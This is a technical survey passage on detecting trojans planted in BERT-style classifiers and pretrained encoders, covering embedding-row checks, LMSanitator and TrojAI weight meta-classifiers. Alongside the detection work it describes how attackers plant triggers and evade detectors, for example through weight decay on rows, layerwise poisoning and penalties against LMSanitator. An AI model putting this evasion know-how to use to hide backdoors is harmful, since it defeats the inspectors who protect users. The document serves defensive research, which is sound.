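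For the sentence test, the inspector could insert each flagged token into 200 negative reviews that the model classifies correctly. If "cf" flips all 200 and random rare tokens flip about 4%, the model has a trojan or a defect just as serious. Words such as "great" will also flip some reviews because they are positive. Kurita and colleagues therefore ran this test on the entire vocabulary and plotted each word's flip rate against its frequency. The triggers for reviews and offensive language stood out as rare words with high flip rates, but those for spam were harder to distinguish.

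Testing the whole vocabulary on 200 reviews takes about 6.1 million classifications, which is practical for a model the size of BERT. This test also catches single-token triggers whose rows look normal, so an inspector who can run the classifier should do it even if no row stands out. Reading the rows first mainly saves time, and it is more useful when running the model takes a lot of compute or the planted behaviour is unknown.

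### How much of the trojan the row contains

The row test works best when the attacker targeted the embeddings. Many attackers would instead add poisoned examples to the training data and let training change every layer. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on BERT, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Training only the embeddings moved the rows of trigger words almost 0.1 further than other rows on average. Training all layers moved them only 0.01 further. In the invented example above, an extra 0.01 would raise a rare token's score by about 1.7, which is too little to flag it.

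Repairs confirm that the row often contains only part of the trojan. After an existing repair method left the ASR of seven trojans at 100%, Zhang and colleagues restored the 200 highest-scoring rows to their base values. This lowered the ASR to about 11% on average for the three trojans that had used embedding attacks, but left it at 100% for the four planted through poisoned data alone.

Jiang and colleagues likewise restored the base rows of suspicious tokens in a model whose trigger was a sentence, and the ASR was still 99.88%. Replacing those rows with the row of the padding token, which carries no meaning, cut the ASR to 4.91%. The later layers had probably learned to respond to the words' original vectors. If restoring a flagged row removes the trojan, the inspector has located it, but if the trojan remains, the token may still be the trigger.

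### Inspecting the rows without a base

Without a base, the inspector can only compare the rows with one another. The simplest check is length, which Yang and colleagues' rescaling defeats.

Nearest neighbours are more informative. In a clean model, the rows closest to "cf" should mostly belong to other letter strings and abbreviations. After embedding surgery, they should include the rows of words such as "great". The surgery also gives every trigger the same starting row, so nearly identical rows for several unrelated rare tokens would be suspicious, although later training may separate them. A row optimised by Yang and colleagues' method need not resemble that of any real word, so it may have no close neighbours.

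The inspector can also test whether a token's row points towards one of the classifier's labels. Many layers separate the embeddings from the classifier's head, so instead of comparing the two directly, the inspector can subtract the average row for known negative words from the average for positive words and measure how closely each rare token's row aligns with the result. If the inspector can run the model, a better reference is the average change in a row that would most increase the positive score. A rare token that aligns with a label more strongly than "great" or "terrible" is worth testing in sentences. Neither Kurita and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested this method as a detector, and it only works on a model with labels. A pretrained encoder that has no labels yet may carry a trojan meant to work on any later task, and it requires different checks.

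### Under-trained tokens and other false alarms

Some rows look abnormal in clean models too. A tokenizer is often trained on different data from the model, so the vocabulary can include tokens that almost never appear in the model's training data. The best-known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) looked for such tokens in a wide range of open models and found some in every one. They typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The number of confirmed tokens ranged from 6 in Jamba v0.1 to 3,161 in Gemma 2B.

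Under-trained tokens resemble poisoned ones in two ways. In the many models with separate input and output matrices, the input rows of under-trained tokens either shrink towards zero under weight decay or stay at their small starting values. In models that use one matrix for both, every training step lowers the scores of tokens that are never the right answer, which pushes their rows in a shared direction. A search for rows with unusual lengths or for near-identical rows would therefore flag many harmless tokens.

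Subtracting the base removes most of this problem, because the base has the same odd rows. Those rows can still distort the measure of direction. If a row has a length of only 0.01, a tiny sideways move of 0.01 turns it by 45 degrees. The inspector should flag a row that has turned sharply only if it also moved an unusual distance.

Under-trained tokens can also mislead the sentence test, because they sometimes make a generative model write nonsense, much like a trojan that produces gibberish. If the base model also writes nonsense when given the same token, the cause probably predates the fine-tuning. The inspection should still include these tokens, because a token that almost never occurs in ordinary text makes an excellent trigger.

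Later tools can help the inspector list these tokens in advance. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), GlitchHunter looks for dense clusters of embedding rows, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain about the next token. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs such tokens by changing how the text is split, without changing the model's weights.

Ordinary fine-tuning also causes false alarms. Drug names are rare in general text but common in medical records, so their rows may move a long way in a harmless medical classifier. The clean TrojAI models whose training data contained triggers with correct labels pose the same problem. Jiang and colleagues inserted triggers into 10% of the training examples, with and without changing the labels, and the rows moved significantly further when the labels changed. Planting a trojan therefore moves a row further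 than exposure to the word alone, but an inspector who doesn't know how often a word occurred in training can't easily tell which of them moved it.

### Trojans that leave the rows looking normal

The row test requires the trigger to have its own row. Jiang and colleagues used the sentence "I watched a 3D movie" as one trigger, but its words are common and their rows also change for legitimate reasons. Their other triggers included a biblical style and a particular sentence structure. For these, they treated conjunctions and punctuation as the trigger tokens and could see their rows change, but only by retraining the embeddings on the poisoned data, which an inspector doesn't have. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

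An attacker can also keep the trojan out of the embeddings. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) describes training the trojan into layers that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes. The trigger can be a combination of tokens, which would also defeat a test that inserts one word at a time.

Even an attacker who uses a single rare word as the trigger can limit how far that word's embedding row moves. Zhang and colleagues tried this by applying heavy weight decay to the row during training. The ASR was still 100% and clean accuracy was 91.3%, so hiding the change had little effect on either.

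The test also finds nothing if the embeddings were frozen during fine-tuning, which is normal for LoRA adapters. Petrowitsch and colleagues' trigger search still works in this case because it uses changes in the matrices that read from the residual stream, not changes in the embeddings.

### Evidence from generative models

Nearly all these results come from BERT classifiers, and few studies have tested row inspection on generative models. The most encouraging evidence comes from a trojan-finding competition run by Rando and colleagues. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that the winners ranked tokens by how far fine-tuning had moved their input embeddings. But the competition's models were known to be trojaned, so the result is little evidence of how often the method would raise false alarms on clean ones.

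Two other studies are related but don't test this method. Jiang and colleagues applied their defence to Llama 2 7B and cut the ASR of a sentence trigger to 5.2%, but they did so during training, with access to the poisoned data. They leave open whether it works on more advanced language models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) examined six models with triggers planted in the embedding rows of "mn", "gogle" and "cf". It tested a detector called BEAT, which runs the model and looks for inputs that disturb its refusals. BEAT separated triggered from ordinary inputs well for only one of the six models, with a ROC-AUC of 0.926. The poor results reflect BEAT's design, because the trojans changed classifications, not refusals. Comparing the embedding rows might have worked better on these models, but the study doesn't report such a test.

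The search is likely to be harder in generative models. If the model uses the same matrix for input and output, every training step changes every row, so the rows for rare tokens no longer stay nearly unchanged. The tokenizer also splits many triggers that look like one word into several tokens. The sentence test is harder too, because there is no fixed list of labels to watch and the inspector has to notice an unknown behaviour in free text.

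Tokens added to the base model's vocabulary need separate attention. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes an attack that adds one token and its row to a donor model, where the token has no noticeable effect. When a user transplants the donor's tokenizer into another model, the transplant software builds a new row for the token, and the second model starts to output it. Anyone who transplants a tokenizer should therefore inspect the new rows in the finished model, even if the donor passed inspection.

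## Checking a pretrained encoder for trojans that survive any later task

Most of the attackers described so far knew what the victim's model would be used for, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. Someone who publishes a general encoder usually doesn't know this, because one user may train it to sort news stories and another to catch spam, each adding a new classifier head. A task-agnostic trojan works in both cases because the attacker plants it in the encoder's output, which any later head takes as input.

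### Tying a trigger to an output vector

A BERT classifier normally reads a single vector. The software puts a special classification token at the start of each text, and the final layer's vector at that position (768 numbers in the base version) represents the whole text. If f₀ is the original encoder and f the trojaned one, the attacker chooses a vector v and trains f so that

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) for ordinary text x, and f(x with trigger) ≈ v for every x.

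A head added later computes its label from this vector. The encoder maps all triggered texts to nearly the same vector, so they all get the same label regardless of their content. The attacker can't know in advance which label that will be, but can find out by sending the finished system a few triggered texts.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, called v a "predefined output representation", and their attack is known as POR. They trained a copy of BERT alongside a frozen original. On ordinary text, the training penalised any difference between the two models' outputs. On triggered text, it pulled the classification token's vector towards v and kept the vectors at the other positions as they were.

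A single trigger may produce a label that is no use to the attacker, so Shen and colleagues planted several triggers whose vectors are far apart. A simple head computes its scores as Wv + b. Replacing v with −v gives −Wv + b, which usually reverses a two-way decision if b is small. For tasks with more labels, they divided the vector into three blocks and filled each with either 1s or −1s, which gives eight vectors. The eight triggers reached 95% of the labels on average in a news task with four topics, and 68% in a task with nine labels.

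*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes NeuBA, an attack that also ties each trigger to a fixed vector but uses BERT's normal pretraining task instead of a frozen copy to keep the model useful. After fine-tuning for sentiment, toxicity and spam, the best trigger for each label had an ASR between 92% and 100%. When Shen and colleagues tested the published NeuBA model, its six triggers had an average ASR of 31%, ranging from 6.5% to 98.7%. The higher figures are the better guide to the danger, because an attacker who can try all six triggers needs only one that works.

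*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the encoder on random answers, with no chosen vector. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and the attack replaces the correct words with random ones whenever the sentence contains a trigger, so that later models give wrong answers but not any particular answer. A sentiment classifier built on the trojaned encoder was 51% accurate on triggered text, compared with 92% for a clean model on the same text. A model that finds names in text scored 41 instead of 88.

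An accuracy of 51% on a two-way task could mean that the model answers randomly or that it gives the same answer every time. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 99.1% for BadPre on the same sentiment task, even after a defence based on fine-tuning, which suggests that the model gives the same answer every time. This would make sense, because a model trained on random answers does best by making the same guess for every sentence. BadPre may therefore produce something close to a fixed vector, although it isn't designed to.

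### How much survives fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues measured survival by counting how many times they had to insert a trigger to change the label. For most of their nine triggers, this number stayed about the same until the fine-tuning set reached 128,000 examples. With 512,000 examples, the trojan no longer worked. Most of the classification datasets they found on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples, so ordinary fine-tuning would often leave the trojan in place. Training for 25 passes over the same data did not remove it either.

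The two studies got different results for common words. In Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' tests, triggers that occurred in the fine-tuning data worked much less well than rarer ones, with an average ASR below 20% on spam. Shen and colleagues used the trigger "the", which occurred about 40,000 times in their fine-tuning data, yet fewer than two insertions were enough on average to change a review's label. The triggers that fine-tuning weakened were words that mattered to the task, such as "great", which took 8.4 insertions, and "bad", which took 14.8.

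The difference may come from how Shen and colleagues planted the triggers. They inserted each trigger five times into every poisoned text, so the encoder learned to respond to repetition, and a few ordinary uses of "the" did not set off the trojan. A search limited to rare words could therefore miss triggers that are common words.

### Why searching for a target label fails

To invert a trigger on a classifier, an inspector normally picks a label, searches for a short insertion that makes the classifier assign that label to every text, and repeats the search for the other labels. This procedure can't be applied directly to an encoder without a classification head, because it has no labels.

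Adding a head doesn't solve the problem. *BadEncoder* (2021) planted trojans in image encoders and trained classifiers on top of them. Neural Cleanse, a well-known inversion method for images, failed to flag any of the classifiers. For text, *LMSanitator* (2023) trojaned 12 encoders with POR, gave each a head for classifying news into four topics, and used PICCOLO to search each one for triggers 20 times. The searches converged for only five of the encoders, and none found a real trigger.

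PICCOLO replaces the tokenizer and embedding matrix with extra layers, so that the search for a trigger can move smoothly instead of jumping from word to word. Wei and colleagues found that the extra depth makes the search harder. With these trojans, the search succeeds only if it starts very close to the trigger.

### Searching for the planted vector

Wei and colleagues' own method, LMSanitator, looks for v instead of the trigger's words. It relies on two effects of a fixed-vector trojan: the trigger moves the encoder's output much further than other words do, and it makes the outputs for different sentences nearly identical. The inspector needs about 2,000 ordinary sentences and proceeds as follows:

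1. Insert seven adjustable vectors at a random position among a sentence's token embeddings. Seven is enough for most triggers of up to three words.
2. Run the encoder on batches of 32 sentences, with and without the insertion, and adjust the seven vectors to make the loss L (below) as small as possible.
3. Repeat the search 30 times, starting from the embeddings of different vocabulary tokens.
4. Discard any result whose inserted vectors contain values outside the range found in real embeddings, or whose outputs still vary between sentences. If any result remains, flag the encoder as trojaned.

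The loss is

L = −MSE(F, F₀) − H(F) − 0.5 · MSE(F, c).

F is the output with the insertion and F₀ the output without it. MSE is the mean squared difference between two vectors, so the first term favors insertions that change the output a lot. H is an entropy that is highest when all the sentences in a batch give the same output. The last term pushes the search away from a vector c it has already found, so that it can find others.

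The test for identical outputs is strict because the usual entropy threshold for a batch of 32 is 3.446, close to the maximum of ln 32, or about 3.466.

LMSanitator runs the encoder thousands of times, so it is not weight analysis. It also doesn't normally recover the trigger, because the seven vectors need not match any real tokens. The inspector learns that some input produces v, but not which input.

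Wei and colleagues tested it on 480 clean and 480 trojaned models. It flagged 440 of the trojaned ones (91.7%) and wrongly flagged 29 of the clean ones (6.0%), for an overall accuracy of 92.8%. The times in the table below are for one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. RoBERTa is a later encoder similar to BERT.

| Encoder | Clean models flagged, of 120 | Trojaned models missed, of 120 | Time per model |
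|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 | 5 | 7 minutes |
| BERT-large | 8 | 8 | 16 minutes |
| RoBERTa-base | 13 | 0 | 6 minutes |
| RoBERTa-large | 8 | 27 | 16 minutes |

A longer search, with 1,000 restarts, takes 3.5 to 24 hours, depending on the encoder. It found 239 of the 252 vectors planted in 42 encoders, and 11 of the 12 in two NeuBA models that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues put on Hugging Face. Someone who has to keep using a trojaned encoder can then watch for outputs that resemble the vectors it found.

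The false-alarm rate may not hold for the encoders that inspectors most need to check. The clean models in the tests were public encoders fine-tuned for ordinary classification tasks. None had been trained further on medical or legal text, which changes an encoder in other ways. Wei and colleagues also adjusted the thresholds for each architecture using five trojaned examples, so an inspector with an unfamiliar architecture would first have to make trojaned examples of it.

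An attacker who knows about LMSanitator can make trojans harder for it to detect. When the attacker planted only one single-word trigger, LMSanitator caught 77% of RoBERTa-large models. Wei and colleagues also added a training penalty that kept the outputs for triggered sentences from becoming too similar. At one setting, the detection rate for RoBERTa-base fell to 50% while the ASR was still 78%. The attacker had less control, because a trigger produced its expected label only 38% of the time, but a spammer might well accept that trade-off. A stronger penalty cut detection to 3% but also reduced the ASR to 41%.

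All the attacks in these tests used fixed vectors. Wei and colleagues did not try BadPre, so it is unknown whether LMSanitator would detect it.

### What the weights alone can show

If the encoder is a modified version of a public one, the inspector can study ΔW, as with a fine-tuned model. An original often exists even when the supplier claims to have trained the encoder from scratch, because modifying a public encoder takes much less computation. Wei and colleagues planted trojans in RoBERTa-base in less than 25 minutes on one graphics card. The test for shared ancestry described earlier could expose a false claim of training from scratch.

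The inspector should concentrate on the layers above the embeddings. Shen and colleagues swapped the embedding matrices of a clean BERT and a BERT trojaned with POR. The trojaned layers still produced the planted vector with clean embeddings, and the clean layers behaved almost normally with trojaned embeddings, even on triggered text. Checking the embedding rows would therefore probably miss a POR trojan.

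In the upper layers, ΔW should contain strong output directions that lead towards the planted vectors, because every poisoned example pulls the output towards one of them. But specialised training also creates strong directions, and none of these studies measured whether the trojan's directions stand out. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that resetting BERT's pooler, a small layer between the encoder and the head, cut NeuBA's ASR from 93% to 7% on one sentiment label, but it was still 58% on the other, so the pooler held only part of the trojan.

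If an encoder really was pretrained from scratch, there are no original weights to subtract from its own. The inspector would need a meta-classifier trained on other encoders, and pretraining enough of them is expensive. No published meta-classifier appears to have been trained on text encoders. TABDet is a single detector for models that perform different language tasks. It does not test for task-agnostic trojans, although *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls it "task-agnostic".

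Research on image encoders has gone further. Feng, Tao and colleagues tested a detector called DECREE on more than 400 trojaned encoders in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023). DECREE needs no classifier head or labels, but it is not a meta-classifier.

### Encoders used for search and image generation

Many encoders never get a classifier head. Search systems use them as embedding models to turn texts into vectors, which the systems then compare. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) describes research on trojans in embedding models as still at an early stage.

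Some coding assistants search for existing code before writing more, and one attack targets the model that does this search. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) trained the search model to associate certain words in a request with certain names in code. An attacker who puts those names in malicious code can make it more likely to be retrieved when a request contains the chosen words. This trojan links two kinds of input and does not need to map every triggered text to one vector, so LMSanitator may not find it.

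Image generators also rely on text encoders. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) studies attacks on generators with several text encoders, where the attacker can modify one or more of them so that a trigger in the prompt produces a chosen subject or style. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) measures how far such attacks shift the encoder's output on prompts without the trigger. If the shift is consistent, an inspector who has the original encoder could find it without knowing the trigger.

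For language models, *Patronus* (2025) also deals with detecting and removing trojans that pass from a pretrained model to later tasks. Shen and colleagues left text generation to future work. A generative model normally comes with its output head, so the attacker can see which token a planted vector would produce. The task-agnostic method would matter more if a user replaced that head, for example to turn the model into a classifier.

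### Testing before or after fine-tuning

Testing the encoder before fine-tuning lets one test cover every later use, and it catches the trojan before fine-tuning can move the outputs for triggered text away from the vector the attacker planted. Wei and colleagues adapted a trojaned RoBERTa to a news task with 6,000 examples. The outputs for triggered text were far from the planted vector after full fine-tuning, but still close to it after prompt-tuning, which freezes the encoder and trains only a few added vectors.

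A test run before fine-tuning can't detect a trojan that enters through poisoned fine-tuning data. It may also lead users to reject an encoder whose trojan would not have survived fine-tuning, though this matters little if a trusted alternative is available.

Testing the finished classifier shows what the deployed system will do, and the inspector can again insert tokens into sentences and check whether the predictions shift to one label. In Shen and colleagues' tests, one insertion was enough for short film reviews, but spam emails needed five or six on average, so the inspector may have to insert each token several times. Trying single tokens would also miss some very short triggers, such as "uw", which BERT splits into two tokens. The first token had no effect alone, however often Shen and colleagues inserted it.

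An encoder may still contain a trojan even if one classifier built on it passes a test. Another team may fine-tune the encoder on less data and keep a trojan that the first team's training erased. The label that a trigger produces also depends on the random starting values of the classifier's head, so a trigger that fails against one spam filter may get messages past another.

An inspector who can run both tests should run LMSanitator on the encoder first, then the sentence test on each finished classifier. If the supplier delivers only a finished classifier, the inspector can remove the head and run LMSanitator on what remains. LMSanitator's detection rate would probably be lower than 91.7% in that case, because Wei and colleagues measured that rate on trojaned encoders with no further fine-tuning.

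## Training a weight classifier on labelled text models

A meta-classifier needs many labelled models to learn from, which is feasible for text classifiers but takes too much compute for pretrained encoders. TrojAI's teams received models that were already trained and labelled, and their results are the best evidence of how well this method works on text.

### Turning weights into features

A classifier built on BERT's base version has about 110 million weights in about 200 tensors (the matrices and vectors that make up the model). The simplest meta-classifiers summarise each tensor in a few numbers, called features. Reese and colleagues describe several kinds:

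| Feature | Calculation | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Moments | Mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis | Whether the weights are spread out, lopsided or prone to extreme values |
| Norms | For example, the square root of the sum of squared weights | The tensor's overall size |
| Singular values | The largest few, or the stable rank (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁² | Whether a few directions dominate |
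| Histogram | The share of weights that fall into each of, say, 100 ranges | The whole distribution |

The stable rank of a matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 is 12/9, or 1.33, because one direction dominates. If all four values were equal, it would be 4.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average norms of clean and trojaned image classifiers from TrojAI overlapped so much that a threshold on them was right only half the time. This was despite the natural expectation that trojaned models would have larger norms, since a small trigger has to produce a strong reaction. A random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) was right for 64% of unseen models when given the norm of every tensor separately, so the information was in the combination of norms. Huster and colleagues say they cannot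 explain why these features work.

This is why the teams fed their features into a trained classifier instead of looking for one suspicious number. Many used boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. They can learn a rule like "trojaned if the norm is high in layer 3 and low in layer 7". Logistic regression, a simpler method, multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability that the model is trojaned.

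The steps are the same for either classifier:

1. Collect clean and trojaned models of the same architecture, and set some aside.
2. Compute the same features for every model.
3. Keep the features that best separate clean from trojaned models.
4. Fit the classifier on the models that were not set aside.
5. Score the models that were, and compare the scores with their labels.

The last step matters more here than in most machine learning because the inspector has few examples and many features. Twenty features for each of 200 tensors make 4,000, and the inspector may have only 40 labelled models, so some features will separate trojaned models from clean ones by chance.

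### The linear weight classifier

Huster and colleagues dispensed with summaries and treated every weight as a feature. They asked whether a single weighted sum of a model's weights could separate clean models from trojaned ones. Their method has six steps:

1. **Flatten.** Write all the model's tensors out as one long list of numbers. Leave out any tensor whose size differs between models, such as a head with a different number of labels.
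2. **Subtract a reference.** Subtract the weights of the public model from which all the examples were fine-tuned.
3. **Normalise.** Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its entries.
4. **Select tensors.** Fit a separate logistic regression to each tensor, test it on held-out models, and keep the 25 tensors with the highest average ROC-AUC.
5. **Select weights.** Within those tensors, rank the models by the value of one weight at a time and compute the ROC-AUC of that ranking. Keep the 1,000 weights whose ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
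6. **Fit.** Train a logistic regression on the 1,000 weights.

For a list x of selected weights, the last step gives the probability that the model is trojaned as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·x + b)),

where training chooses the coefficients c and the constant b.

Subtracting the reference is useful only in combination with the normalisation. On its own, it shifts every model by the same amount, which b can absorb. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so the standard deviation of an unsubtracted tensor mostly reflects pretraining. If it differs by 0.5% between two models, dividing by it introduces a 0.5% difference in every weight, which may be as large as the change from fine-tuning. After subtraction, the standard deviation measures the size of the fine-tuning change. A model that moved twice as far as another in the same direction then gives the same features, so the classifier can compare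 the pattern of the changes regardless of how long each model was trained.

Selecting tensors first prevents the largest ones from taking most of the 1,000 places. Huster and colleagues give the example of a normalisation layer with 64 weights and an embedding matrix with 20 million. The small layer may be more informative, but the matrix has far more weights that could seem informative by chance.

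In a large model, many weights will separate a small set of clean and trojaned models by chance. Suppose an inspector has 20 clean and 20 trojaned models, each with 100 million weights that vary independently and are unrelated to the trojan. The 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups would still each have a ROC-AUC close to 0.9 or 0.1 on those 40 models. A high score on the models used to select the weights is therefore not evidence that the weights can detect trojans.

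With 1,000 features and a few dozen examples, logistic regression can also fit the training labels perfectly in many ways, so Huster and colleagues add a penalty on large coefficients to choose among them. They try penalty strengths from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴, hold out a random 10% of the models 30 times for each, and keep the strength with the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out models. An inspector who copies the method should repeat both selection steps inside each split, because the held-out models' scores will look too good if those models have already helped to choose the weights.

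The method compares the weight at the same position in each model, so it depends on the hidden units being in the same order, which is normally true when every model starts from the same base. Summary statistics of the weights don't depend on this order.

### Results in the text rounds

TrojAI's text-classifier rounds covered sentiment classification, named-entity recognition (labelling each word as part of a person's name, a place and so on) and question answering (marking the part of a passage that answers a question). The table shows the rounds that Reese and colleagues analysed. Its last column averages only the entries that reached a minimum score, so it describes the better detectors rather than a typical one. The researchers lowered that minimum for Round 8.

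| Round | Task | Models analysed | Architectures | Mean ROC-AUC of qualifying entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (April 2021) | Sentiment | 504 | Several, including DistilBERT | 0.907 |
| 7 (May 2021) | Named entities | 384 | Several, including BERT | 0.896 |
| 8 (September 2021) | Question answering | 360 | A small set | 0.884 |
| 9 (January 2022) | All three | 420 | RoBERTa, DistilBERT, Electra | 0.880 |
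| 15 (August 2023) | Question answering | 240 | TinyRoBERTa, MobileBERT and one other | 0.935 |

Half the models in Round 8 were trojaned, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. Reese and colleagues left out Round 5, the first sentiment round, because teams solved it immediately and because some models labelled clean were poisoned. Their report titles Round 9 "Summarization", but NIST's *trojan detection software challenge nlp summary jan2022 holdout* describes a mixture of the three earlier tasks.

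Round 15 gives the clearest view of weight analysis on text. It had 120 training models, or 40 for each architecture.

| Entry in Round 15 | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Linear classifier without the reference subtraction | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Linear classifier without the tensor selection | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Weight statistics | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Best other entry on the leaderboard | 0.99 | 0.34 |

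Both kinds of weight analysis worked well. The statistics came from a team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, whose program took about 50 minutes to score all the models. Its cross-entropy of 0.09 is doubtful, because Huster and colleagues list 0.25 as the best in the round, and three entries from an ICSI team average 0.38 in another chapter of Reese and colleagues' report.

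Subtracting the reference weights and selecting tensors each added 0.06 or 0.07 to the linear classifier's ROC-AUC, so an inspector who doesn't know the base model loses some accuracy but can still use the method. Huster and colleagues ran the same program on every round, while most of their competitors adapted theirs to each round.

Round 9 was much harder for the linear classifier. Each combination of task and architecture needs its own classifier, so the 210 training models gave only about 23 examples for each of the nine combinations. Many of the classifiers did poorly, as expected with so few examples. In a model the size of DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, about 100 irrelevant weights would perfectly separate clean from trojaned models among 23 examples by chance.

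After the round, Huster and colleagues added the published test models to the training set and tested on the holdout set. All nine classifiers then had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.6, averaging 0.77. According to NIST, the holdout set had 410 models. If the test set was about as large, each classifier had roughly 70 training examples. Huster and colleagues say elsewhere that their method generally needs about 50, but they base this on image classifiers, and 50 was clearly not enough for some of these text models. In the same round, a detector from the research institute SRI, which used histograms of weights and singular values, had a leaderboard score of 0.77.

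The 40 examples per architecture in Round 15 worked far better than 70 did in Round 9, so the number of examples isn't the only thing that matters. The labelled models also have to resemble the model being tested. In Round 13, which used object-detection models, the training and test models came from different distributions and had different triggers, and the linear classifier barely beat chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.52. Its cross-entropy of 1.14 was far worse than answering 0.5 every time would have given, because it assigned high probabilities to the wrong label for many models.

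An inspector can't rule out a similar failure by looking at the classifier, because nothing in the method ensures that the 1,000 weights are related to a trojan. They may reflect some other difference in how the clean and trojaned examples were trained. The safest check is to test the classifier on models that someone else trained, with triggers that do not appear in the reference population.

### Competitors that run the model

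Most of the strongest alternatives to weight analysis in these rounds searched for a trigger. A team led by Purdue University developed PICCOLO, which failed on trojaned encoders but did well on these classifiers. It replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, so that it can move smoothly between words. It adjusts these probabilities until the inserted "word" makes the model misclassify a set of sample texts. The words that end up with high probabilities are suspects, but they often don't work as triggers, because the real trigger may have several words. PICCOLO therefore also checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any suspect word.

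According to Reese and colleagues, PICCOLO achieved a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them trojaned, from three text rounds and two more advanced attacks. It ranked first in Rounds 6 and 7.

The same team's DBS also searches over mixtures of tokens, but forces the mixture to settle on real ones. It gives each token a score s and computes its share of the mixture as

share of token i = e^(sᵢ/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …),

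where τ is called the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them shares of 73% and 27%. A temperature of 0.1 gives the first token more than 99.99%. A low temperature yields a usable token but makes the search likely to get stuck on a bad one. DBS starts with a high temperature and changes it as the search proceeds, gradually narrowing the search.

The Purdue team tested DBS on 1,584 transformer models from Rounds 6 to 8 and 120 models with stealthier trojans. Its detection accuracy was up to 43 percentage points higher than the weakest of four earlier methods and up to 12 points higher than the closest. Retraining models with the triggers DBS found cut the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. A weight classifier outputs only a probability, so it provides no triggers for this kind of repair.

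TABDet, a meta-classifier from SRI and its partners, runs the suspect model on inputs with candidate triggers and classifies it from its logits, the raw scores from the final layer. A sentiment model produces one set of logits per text and a named-entity model produces one per word, so TABDet condenses the logits into a summary of fixed size. This lets it learn from models for all three tasks at once, which would help in a case like Round 9, where the linear classifier had to divide its 210 examples into nine groups.

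Trigger inversion may also account for the best result in Round 15. The winning ROC-AUC of 0.99 and cross-entropy of 0.34 match those of the only qualifying entry from the Purdue team's consortium, though Reese and colleagues don't say which method it used. The winner beat the linear classifier by only 0.02 in ROC-AUC, a small difference for a test of this size, and did worse on cross-entropy. For text classifiers, an inspector with enough labelled examples loses little accuracy by not running the model.

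Combining the teams' detectors worked better than using any one alone. Analysts at Johns Hopkins University trained a further classifier on the scores from each team's best entry. This lowered the cross-entropy from 0.256 for the best single entry to 0.146 in Round 6, and from 0.303 to 0.256 in Round 9. The combined classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled test models that no single entry had seen, but the improvement suggests that the teams' detectors made different mistakes.

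### Which models were harder to judge

Reese and colleagues compared the accuracy of the qualifying entries on different groups of models to find out where detectors fail. These entries include weight classifiers and methods that run the model, so the table describes the state of the field, not just weight analysis.

| Round | Harder group | Accuracy | Comparison group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
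| 6 | Trained for 94 or more passes over the data | 81% | Fewer passes | 89% |
| 7 | Trigger type labelled "word1" | 47% | All other models | 90% |
| 8 | Phrase as trigger | 77% | Word as trigger | 91% |
| 9 | Phrase trigger in a named-entity model | 32% | All other models | 86% |
| 9 | Phrase trigger in a sentiment model | 66% | All other models | 85% |
| 15 | TinyRoBERTa | 74% | MobileBERT | 94% |

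The detectors' worst results were all on particular types of trigger. Their accuracy on models with phrase triggers was 32%, and since all of these models are trojaned, the detectors missed about two thirds of them. The round's average ROC-AUC of 0.88 does not reflect this weakness, and an attacker who knew about it would choose a phrase trigger. In Round 15, by contrast, no property of the trigger changed accuracy by more than 2%.

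Architecture made little difference in the earlier rounds but mattered in Round 15. One explanation is that a trojan can be stored as small changes to many weights when a model has many more than its task requires, while a small model needs more noticeable changes to some weights. This fits the sizes of MobileBERT, which has about 25 million weights, and TinyRoBERTa, which has about 82 million. It also fits Round 9, where Huster and colleagues' question-answering classifiers did better on Electra and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa.

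The ICSI team also saw accuracy fall as models grew, even when they kept the dataset and trigger type fixed. They warn that this comparison is confounded. Larger models have more features, so the meta-classifier needs more examples to avoid fitting noise, and some architectures may show trojans more clearly than others of the same size. Huster and colleagues suggest that developers could make trojans easier to find by using models no larger than the task needs. This advice is hard to follow because most people now start from a general-purpose model.

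The effects of training settings are less consistent. In Round 6, models that trained for longer were harder to judge. In Round 9, models trained for 26 passes or more were easier to judge (97% against 84%), but judging by the numbers, only three models trained that long. Large batches made detection slightly harder in Round 9 and slightly easier in Round 15.

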